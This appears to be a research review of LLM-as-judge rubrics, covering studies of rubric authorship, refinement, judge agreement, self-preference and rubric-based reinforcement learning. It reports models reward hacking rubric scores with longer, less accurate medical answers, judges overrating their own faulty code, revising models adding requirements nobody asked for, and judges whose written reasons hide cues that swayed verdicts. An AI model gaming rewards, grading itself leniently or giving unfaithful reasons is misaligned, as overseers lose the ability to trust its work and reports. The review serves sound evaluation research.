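Judges did better with a model-written rubric than with none, but this gain is hard to interpret because judges without a rubric had to answer without writing any reasoning first. The comparison between model-written and human-written rubrics is easier to interpret. However, three people worked on each human-written rubric, so part of its advantage may come from that effort rather than from human authorship.

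The gap was largest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred response in 25% of safety pairs when it used its own rubrics and in 91% when it used human-written ones, which state when a response should be a refusal.

More computation did not close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sample 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed either model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with only two randomly chosen items from the human checklists, and 85% with eight.

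Judges still made some errors when given a human-written rubric. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### A requirement the user didn't state

One user in RubricBench asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question doesn't give an interest rate. If the 120,000 is a single deposit, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%, so any single answer depends on a guess.

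The human checklist requires the response to notice the missing information, avoid calculating from guesses and ask the user for the rate. The model's rubric requires correct arithmetic for whatever rate the response assumes, so a response that assumed 3% and calculated the savings passed. People preferred the response that asked for the rate, but it failed the model's rubric because it gave no number.

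A person could also reasonably prefer a response that works out an example at 3% and says clearly that the rate is an assumption. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose between such preferences, and the model's rubric reflected a different choice from that of the people whose preferences it was supposed to predict.

To see how common such omissions are, Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five automatic methods with the human ones. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Of the generated criteria, 54% to 76% matched no human criterion, but some of these may be useful. In *From Structure to Validity*, model judges classed 9% to 27% of generated criteria as valid, relevant and missing from the human rubric, depending on the judge and the method.

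### How the choice of pairs enlarges the gap

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that judges find difficult. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- the request combined several requirements, stated or unstated
- the response that people rejected was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, better formatted or more confident in tone
- model judges made at least two reasoning errors when they assessed the pair

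Choosing pairs where length is misleading or where judges made errors removes many cases that a judge would get right without help. This probably explains why GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than a coin toss without a rubric. A model-written rubric can favour the wrong response for similar reasons, for example if it rewards completeness and the longer response covers more points. Nobody chose pairs on which human criteria had failed, so the human rubrics faced no comparable selection.

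The gap must be smaller on some ordinary sets of pairs, because there is less room for improvement. *From Structure to Validity* reports that GLM-4.7-Flash, using rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone, reached 80% on the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, one of RubricBench's sources. Even a perfect rubric could add only 20 points there. Repeating the three-way comparison on a random sample from RubricBench's sources would show how much of the 27 points comes from how RubricBench selected its pairs.

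Still, all three conditions in RubricBench use the same pairs, and the people who wrote the rubrics did not see the responses. The selection of pairs can exaggerate the benefit of a human rubric, but the judges reached up to 85% accuracy, so they could often identify the better response once they had the right criteria.

### Do models apply their own rubrics more consistently?

A model might apply criteria more consistently if it wrote them itself. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics for dialogue, general assistance, news summaries and biomedical summaries. They then scored 50 items from each dataset with their own rubrics and with human-written ones.

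Siro and colleagues report figures that offer little support for their conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics most effectively. They measured consistency by having each model score the items with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time when the models used their own rubrics and 71% when they used human-written ones.

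The type of text mattered much more than who wrote the rubric. The table shows agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, across the criteria in each rubric.

| Author of the rubric | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| People | 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

Agreement on the biomedical summaries was close to chance even with the human rubric, so the models' criteria can't be the main reason for the low agreement. The judges may lack the medical knowledge to assess the summaries, or the summaries may be too similar in quality to tell apart reliably.

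The models' agreement with people followed the same pattern. With human-written rubrics and no worked examples, the models' scores correlated with people's scores at 0.77 to 0.81 on dialogue and −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries. These figures don't cover the models' own rubrics, so GER-Eval can't show whether using those would have made the scores more accurate.

### Rubrics that make a judge worse

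A model-written rubric can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had two models judge pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and from PPE, a set of human preferences. The table shows the models' accuracy as a percentage.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
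|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Written with the full repair method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The model wrote the harmful rubrics from the question alone, without sample answers to show where responses were likely to differ. No later step removed criteria that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that favoured the worse response.

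An accuracy of 42.9% is below chance, which suggests that vague criteria were not the only cause. Some criteria may have favoured the worse response. Ties may also have lowered accuracy, because the judge prefers a response only if its total score is higher. If 30% of pairs tied and counted as wrong, a rubric that was right on 60% of the others would be only 42% accurate overall.

Whether a rubric does harm also depends on the judge. *From Structure to Validity* reports that rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's JudgeBench accuracy from 63% to 59%. In a separate comparison, they raised the accuracy of the much larger Qwen 3.5 397B from 77% to 81%.

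### How the repair works

Shen and colleagues show the rubric writer eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the writer splits it into more specific ones, since a criterion that most answers meet can't separate them. A filter then discards criteria that overlap with others or favour answers by Llama 3 8B over those by the stronger GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

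The last step sets the weights so that closely related criteria don't count the same quality several times. Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, with m equally weighted criteria, it is:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−m μ² / (2σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here μ is how strongly each criterion favours the better response on average, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. The quantity m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] is the effective number of independent criteria. Going from 7 criteria to 20 raises this number by 13 if ρ is 0, but only from 1.75 to 1.90 if ρ is 0.5. The formula assumes that every criterion has a positive μ, so the method has to remove criteria that favour worse responses.

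Much of the improvement may come from the sample answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 62.3% with its own samples alone. Gemini's answers may have shown GPT-4o how to solve problems that it would otherwise have got wrong. A fairer test of the rubric would be to give GPT-4o the same eight answers and ask for a verdict without a rubric.

The method can also produce poor criteria. One user asked for the shortest possible sales email. The initial rubric had seven items, including a limit of 100 words. The repaired rubric had 30, some of which rewarded case studies, statistics, a metaphor and an account of the technology involved. One item still rewarded brevity, but an email that met the other 29 would probably not be short.

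### Testing criteria before using them

If people have already compared some responses, researchers can check whether each criterion predicts those preferences. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) did this for rubrics meant for many prompts, discarding criteria that did not favour the preferred response often enough. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs even though people prefer the longer response only half the time. Discarding such criteria raised average accuracy across three judges from 65.0% to 68.6%.

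*From Structure to Validity*, published in October 2026, describes a way to test proposed criteria without new human labels. For each request, models write two strong, two medium and two weak sample answers, and two judges score these answers on each criterion. After a separate check that the criteria are relevant to the request, the method favours those whose scores vary between answers but agree between judges.

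On 750 pairs from RubricBench, this method raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%, still no better than guessing. A criterion can separate answers consistently while measuring something the user didn't ask for, and without the relevance check, 18% of the revisions the method selected were invalid.

The full method, which also builds the rubric step by step and repairs gaps, did better on other benchmarks. The table gives GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy.

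| Benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Tested and refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 61% | 60% | 64% |
| RewardBench Chat | 87% | 82% | 89% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 80% | 80% | 86% |

The method undid the harm on JudgeBench, but it beat using no rubric by only about one point. Training can also improve the model that writes the rubric. *GenRubric* (2026) reports that three Qwen 3 models wrote better rubrics after training, whether Qwen 3.5 27B or GLM-5.2 applied them.

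### What happens when a model keeps revising a rubric

People often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities, then ask again. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. In their main task, a judge compared security reports on 12 invented cloud systems with an inventory of each system. Asgari and colleagues had planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion in the rubric.

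With a hand-written rubric, 97.2% of the correct reports passed. After Claude Opus 5.5 had revised the rubric four times, 5.6% passed in one run and 11.1% in another. With Claude Haiku 5.5's revisions, 5.6% passed, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5's, 63.9% did. The models kept adding requirements that weren't in the task, especially that the report recommend a fix for each problem.

Because a report must meet every criterion to pass, such additions can cause many correct reports to fail. If each of ten criteria independently fails just 5% of correct reports, only about 60% will pass. In a pairwise comparison, an unnecessary requirement does no harm if both responses meet it or both miss it. This difference may explain why refinement barely changed accuracy in RubricBench but ruined the security rubric.

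The hand-written rubric had an advantage because its author designed it around the planted problems. But it caught none of the 12 reports that left out a real problem its author hadn't anticipated. A revised rubric caught as many as 92% of these omissions, but it also rejected nearly every correct report, which makes it useless in practice.

Testing a rubric on sample answers doesn't help if the model that wrote the rubric also decides which answers should pass. Opus wrote another rubric from scratch, and it passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Asgari and colleagues then had Opus write test reports, decide which ones should pass, and revise the rubric wherever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed with Opus on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Opus had included the unnecessary recommendations in its own examples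 of good reports, so the tests couldn't reveal the mistake.

Showing the model 36 reports with correct pass or fail labels raised the rate to between 81% and 83% in one revision. The model learned that recommendations were optional, and it added a criterion that the report must mention every other real weakness. In later rounds without labels, Opus removed this criterion from nearly every rubric as too vague. The share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

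### Learning from labels, then losing it again

Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets with human labels. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that should be faithful to a source, and SummEdits contains summaries of conversations and meetings. The table shows the percentages of good texts that passed and of flawed texts that the rubric caught.

| Rubric | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: flawed caught |
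|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first version | 42.9 | 91.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| After learning from human labels | 71.4 | 89.3 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| After two further revisions without labels | 48.2 | 94.6 | 58.8 | 85.7 |
| Same revisions, with checks on each change | 71.4 | 91.1 | 68.6 | 85.7 |

On RAGTruth, the model learned from the labels to tolerate paraphrases, light inferences and small errors in minor details. Opus then removed the tolerance for minor errors because it counted every misquoted number or date as unfaithful. That standard is defensible, but the human annotators had used a more lenient one.

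Asgari and colleagues decided which revisions to accept by calculating how much each criterion contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When a report fails two criteria, each gets half the credit if the report is flawed and half the blame if it is correct. A criterion has a unique catch if a flawed report fails only that criterion, so deleting it would let the report pass.

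Across 12 series of revisions to the security rubrics, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught an incorrect report that every other criterion missed, and only 2 had failed a correct one.

The checks in the last row of the table block three kinds of change: deleting a criterion that catches an error no other criterion catches, adding one that fails a correct text, and altering one that came from people or human labels. On the security task, they kept nine of ten series within 5 points of their starting quality. The checks need labelled examples, whereas rewriting the criteria on which judges disagree needs only the judges' answers. They also work less well when the useful lesson is only one clause of a longer criterion, which may explain the partial recovery on SummEdits.

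All the judges and revisers in these experiments were Claude models, and other models might add different requirements. Someone without labels can reduce the risk of harmful additions by letting a model only delete or merge criteria. This restriction did not lower accuracy on the security reports, but on SummEdits the merged criteria were longer and stricter, and the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78% to 71%.

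## Can a rubric make judgements look better without making them more accurate?

A rubric can make judgements look better without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the criteria that five model judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Judges can also share errors or approve their own faulty answers too easily. A model trained on rubric scores can earn higher scores while its answers get worse.

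### Rewriting the disputed criteria

When several judges apply the same rubric and disagree, the wording may be ambiguous. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether such disagreement is enough to find and fix the ambiguous criteria without collecting human marks.

They used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. The judges scored material from three datasets that people had already marked:

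- SummEval: 400 news summaries, which three experts had rated on four qualities
- HealthBench: 1,000 cases in which physicians had decided whether a response met a criterion
- USR Topical-Chat: 360 chat replies, which three people had rated on six qualities

Claude Opus 5.5 first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into smaller criteria; HealthBench's were already separate. On a fifth of the material, each of the five judges marked every criterion as pass, fail or not applicable and gave a reason. Han and Kim then calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed on each criterion. Opus rewrote the most disputed criteria, up to half of those for each quality and never more than five. Han and Kim gave it the cases the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human marks.

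The judges scored the rest of the material with six versions of each rubric:

1. the original guidelines
2. a published judging prompt, such as G-Eval's for the summaries
3. a rewrite by Opus without any information about disagreements
4. the original guidelines as a list of separate criteria
5. that list with the disputed criteria rewritten
6. that list with an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, rewritten

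The table shows what rewriting the disputed criteria changed, with 95% intervals in brackets. The measure of inter-judge agreement is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dataset | Inter-judge agreement, against the original | Human agreement, against the original | Inter-judge agreement, against random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
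| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

Only the two SummEval gains in inter-judge agreement count as effects. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench and the rise in inter-judge agreement on USR have intervals that exclude zero, but neither is significant after correction for nine tests. The USR gain was also below the minimum of 0.05 that Han and Kim set in advance. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of cases, so even a clear effect on those cases would barely have changed the overall figure.

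Rewriting any criterion can add detail and examples, which might help judges agree even if that criterion wasn't disputed. The random edits control for this, so they show whether it helped to find the disputed criteria first. On SummEval, agreement between judges (alpha) was 0.577 with the original guidelines, 0.572 with random edits and 0.646 with the disputed criteria rewritten. Disagreement between judges did therefore identify wording that they read differently.

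Rewriting the disputed criteria increased agreement between judges the most, but it led to slightly lower agreement with people than random edits did. On SummEval, Kendall's tau was 0.494 with the disputed criteria rewritten and 0.516 with random edits. The difference went the same way on the other two datasets, although the intervals for all three differences include zero.

One weakness of the SummEval result is that alpha is sensitive to differences in strictness and Kendall's tau is not. If the rewriting mainly made the judges equally strict, alpha would rise and tau would stay the same, even if the judges' strictness moved closer to the experts'. Han and Kim also compared the experts with the average of the five judges, in which some of the judges' disagreement had already cancelled out. Measuring the average distance between the judges' and experts' scores would show whether the judges'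 strictness had moved closer to the experts'.

### How judges converge on a shared mistake

Suppose a criterion requires a summary to be concise. The experts and three of the five judges take this to mean that it shouldn't repeat itself, while the other two judges take it to mean fewer than 50 words. A 70-word summary without repetition gets three passes and two fails, so the majority is right. An editor who doesn't know what the experts meant then rewrites the criterion as "fewer than 50 words". All five judges now agree, but they wrongly fail the summary.

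Han and Kim suggest that something like this happened on SummEval. They recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, and using a small set of human marks or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

Judges can make the same mistake even when the criterion is clear. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that requires a response not to ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which come from different companies, both passed a response that contained only follow-up questions.

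More worryingly, judges may reward the same superficial qualities. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a model-written investor pitch for a Chinese education company. The pitch forecast rapid growth in for-profit school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, and both praised its professional presentation.

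Song and colleagues then had the judges write down relevant knowledge about the subject and make their own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 because of the regulatory risk, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9. Their scores were much further apart, but at least one judge had found the main problem with the pitch.

Much of the agreement between judges may come from giving them the same form. When Song and colleagues had each judge write its own rubric, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) restored 62% of the total agreement, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under the headings. Judges with different rubrics may be measuring different qualities, so this doesn't prove that the original agreement was shallow. Only a standard outside the judges could show that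 the new scores were better.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used human scores as such a standard. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
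| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but a model and a person agreed only 58% to 66% as well as two people did. Agreement among the models is therefore not enough to show that they could replace people. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, a model and a person agreed 88% as well as two people did.

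Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Averaging five judges removes 80% of the variance in their errors if the errors are independent, but only 40% if their correlation is 0.5. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining scores moved them towards what the models had in common, but no closer to the human view.

Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three financial analysts checked 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a financial report. The models disagreed on 616 pairs, and the analysts also disagreed on 371 (60%) of those. Many of these criteria were probably hard for both people and models to apply consistently.

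### Cheaper judges with the same errors

If judges share errors because they are all the same kind of model, a different kind might catch some of those errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It compares them with three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgements of learners' essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other human-marked work.

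The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Even so, each decision model was significantly less accurate than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

These judges tended to differ from the human marks in the same way. On each of the seven datasets with graded scales, they agreed with one another more than with people. For example, on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, Jev and the three language models had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human marks.

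The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets. The three language models judged these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. That baseline comes from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human mark, so it already allows for a general habit such as strictness. On the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

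Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from datasets in which several people had marked each case, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those 72. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters had learned. On ELLIPSE, the set of learners' essays, people gave one of the top two grades 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most about 4% of the time.

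Shared errors limit how much a second judge can improve accuracy. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model answers first and passes its uncertain cases to a language model. With the three language models as the second judge, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for uncertainty with hindsight. Combining all the judges' verdicts was not significantly more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone.

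The leading judges that Peng and colleagues compared on RuVerBench shared far fewer of their errors. That comparison counted all errors, not just the most confident ones, and used only criteria that people could label reliably. Together with the results on task quality, this suggests that a second judge is more useful when the criterion has a clear right answer.

### Judges that pass their own mistakes

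A model judging its own answer is especially likely to repeat the errors it made when writing it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models that both wrote and judged answers. To be certain of the correct verdicts, they used criteria that a program can check. These were instructions in IFEval, such as using no commas, and software tests in LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to decide whether a piece of code passes each test.

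Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passes criteria that an answer fails. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a judge with rates of 15% and 10% has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for six of the twelve judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
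|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.20) | 2.21 (2.03 to 2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. On LiveCodeBench, eight were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 makes it look less accurate than it was, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5 almost never passed other models' faulty code, so a modest error rate on its own code produces a very large ratio.

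A strong model's faulty code may also be harder to judge because its mistakes are subtler. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed it. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of the effect for that model.

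A model could produce these ratios without recognising or favouring its own work. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when writing code, it may well misread the problem in the same way when judging that code. Researchers could check this by having GPT-5 judge another model's code based on the same misreading.

On HealthBench, whose criteria no program can check, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different model families. GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, compared with how it treated models in general. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by nearly 11 points and the scores of two larger Gemma models by about 8 and 6, but those larger models did not favour themselves. Judges were more likely to overrate their own answers on criteria that carry a penalty and on topics such as emergency referrals.

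Rubrics reduce self-preference to some extent. It was much weaker when judges used a rubric than when they picked the better of two answers, but about as strong as when they gave a direct score. On IFEval, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

### Gains that shrink under another judge

Having a different judge score a model is a simple way to check whether the model has learned to exploit its training judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with their Autorubric software after training Qwen 3 4B to follow complex instructions. The training judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which applied expert-written criteria. On 81 prompts outside the training set, Gemini's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

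The original and trained models wrote new answers for the second check, so something other than the change of judge may have reduced the gain. Rao and Callison-Burch had also picked the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same 81 prompts. The best of ten usually scores well partly by luck, and some of that advantage disappears when the model writes new answers. Having both judges score the same answers would isolate the effect of the judge.

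In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric feedback to improve the instructions they gave Llama 3.1 8B for reviewing ten scientific papers. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for instructions written by an expert. With GPT-5.4-mini judging new reviews, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74, slightly below the expert's 0.78. The gain was less than half as large with the new judge and reviews.

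Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this uncertainty by having different judges score the same answers against the same criteria. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored the answers.

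At regular points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger judges marked as unmet. On medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, hinted at a required point without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a fairly simple way to check for such mistakes during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge.

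### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubrics.

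On a scale from 1 to 7, the model's answers were more complete after training (4.6 to 5.6), but less accurate (4.9 to 4.0) and much less concise (5.7 to 2.8). They were also nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A model can often meet more criteria of the first kind by writing more.

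The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral. The judges still received definitions of five qualities and an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This instruction probably increased their preference for the original model. The drop in factual accuracy is still a drawback if the judges assessed it correctly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and attributes it to adding up points. Its researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The consensus criteria were not used in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged both measures.

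| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with the length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups, with credit only if all in a group hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on one overall rating against the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Trained on rewritten groups that also name serious failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

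Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another case, it advised calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what training on the reward would encourage. Naming a relevant medical term without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

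Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the points are combined matters. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics contain too few penalties, may account for some of the remaining loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that adding unrequested material still raises the score under the improved method. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that scores on some aspects of quality fell during training as the total rubric score rose.

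One overall rating did about as well as the rewritten groups. A grade is easy to correct when a program adds up the ticks, but in this training experiment that method produced the least appropriate answers of any way of combining the criteria.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, appropriateness rose by 16 points when the researchers trained the model on writing tasks, and two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing tasks gave a different result, but suggest that the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

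## Do the written reasons under each criterion show why the model decided as it did?

The reasons a model judge writes often don't show why it reached its verdict. They can leave out something that changed the verdict, or support the verdict without having helped to produce it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (*The Judge Who Never Admits*, 2026) attached invented dates to pairs of stories and then swapped the dates. Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice in at least 71 of 100 pairs, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Experiments with readers suggest that quoted evidence helps people more reliably than a model's explanations and ratings do, but none tested a filled-in rubric.

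### How to test a reason

Suppose a judge marking the pupil's answer about the seasons doesn't give the first mark, and writes that the pupil never mentions the tilt of Earth's axis. A teacher can read the answer to check whether this is true and whether it justifies the missing mark. But the teacher can't tell whether the judge would have given the mark to the same answer with another name at the top.

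To find out, someone has to change only the name and run the judge again on the same answer. If the mark changes but the reason still mentions only the tilt, the reason omits something that affected the mark. Researchers call a detail like the name a cue, meaning information that shouldn't affect the verdict.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, the prompt gave an invented fact about each text, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Six judges saw every pair twice, with the facts swapped the second time. Each judge gave its choice and a brief reason.

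The researchers measured how much more often a judge picked the first text when it had one label instead of the other. If the first story wins 60 times out of 100 with the newer date and 40 times with the older one, the shift is 20 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of verdicts that changed may be larger than the shift. They also counted how often the judge's written reasons mentioned the label.

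The table shows the results on stories. Each cell gives the shift in points towards the first label, then the percentage of reasons that mentioned the cue.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950 | Educated or uneducated author | Human or AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16; 0% | 8; 1.5% | 16; 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9; 1% | 19; 3% | 7; 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31; 0% | 35; 6.5% | 45; 1.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 29; 5% | 74; 13% | 25; 0% |
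| Claude 3 Haiku | 71; 0% | 65; 1.5% | 25; 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14; 0% | 46; 5.5% | 11; 0% |

An accurate reason would mention the cue at least where swapping it changed the verdict. Qwen 3 235B's choices shifted by 74 percentage points with the author's education, so swapping it changed the verdict in at least about three-quarters of the pairs, but only 13% of the model's reasons mentioned education.

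The judges also favoured older authors, but none of the reasons they gave for their judgements of stories mentioned age. Gender had little effect, with shifts of at most 6 points, and the effects of ethnicity were small and inconsistent.

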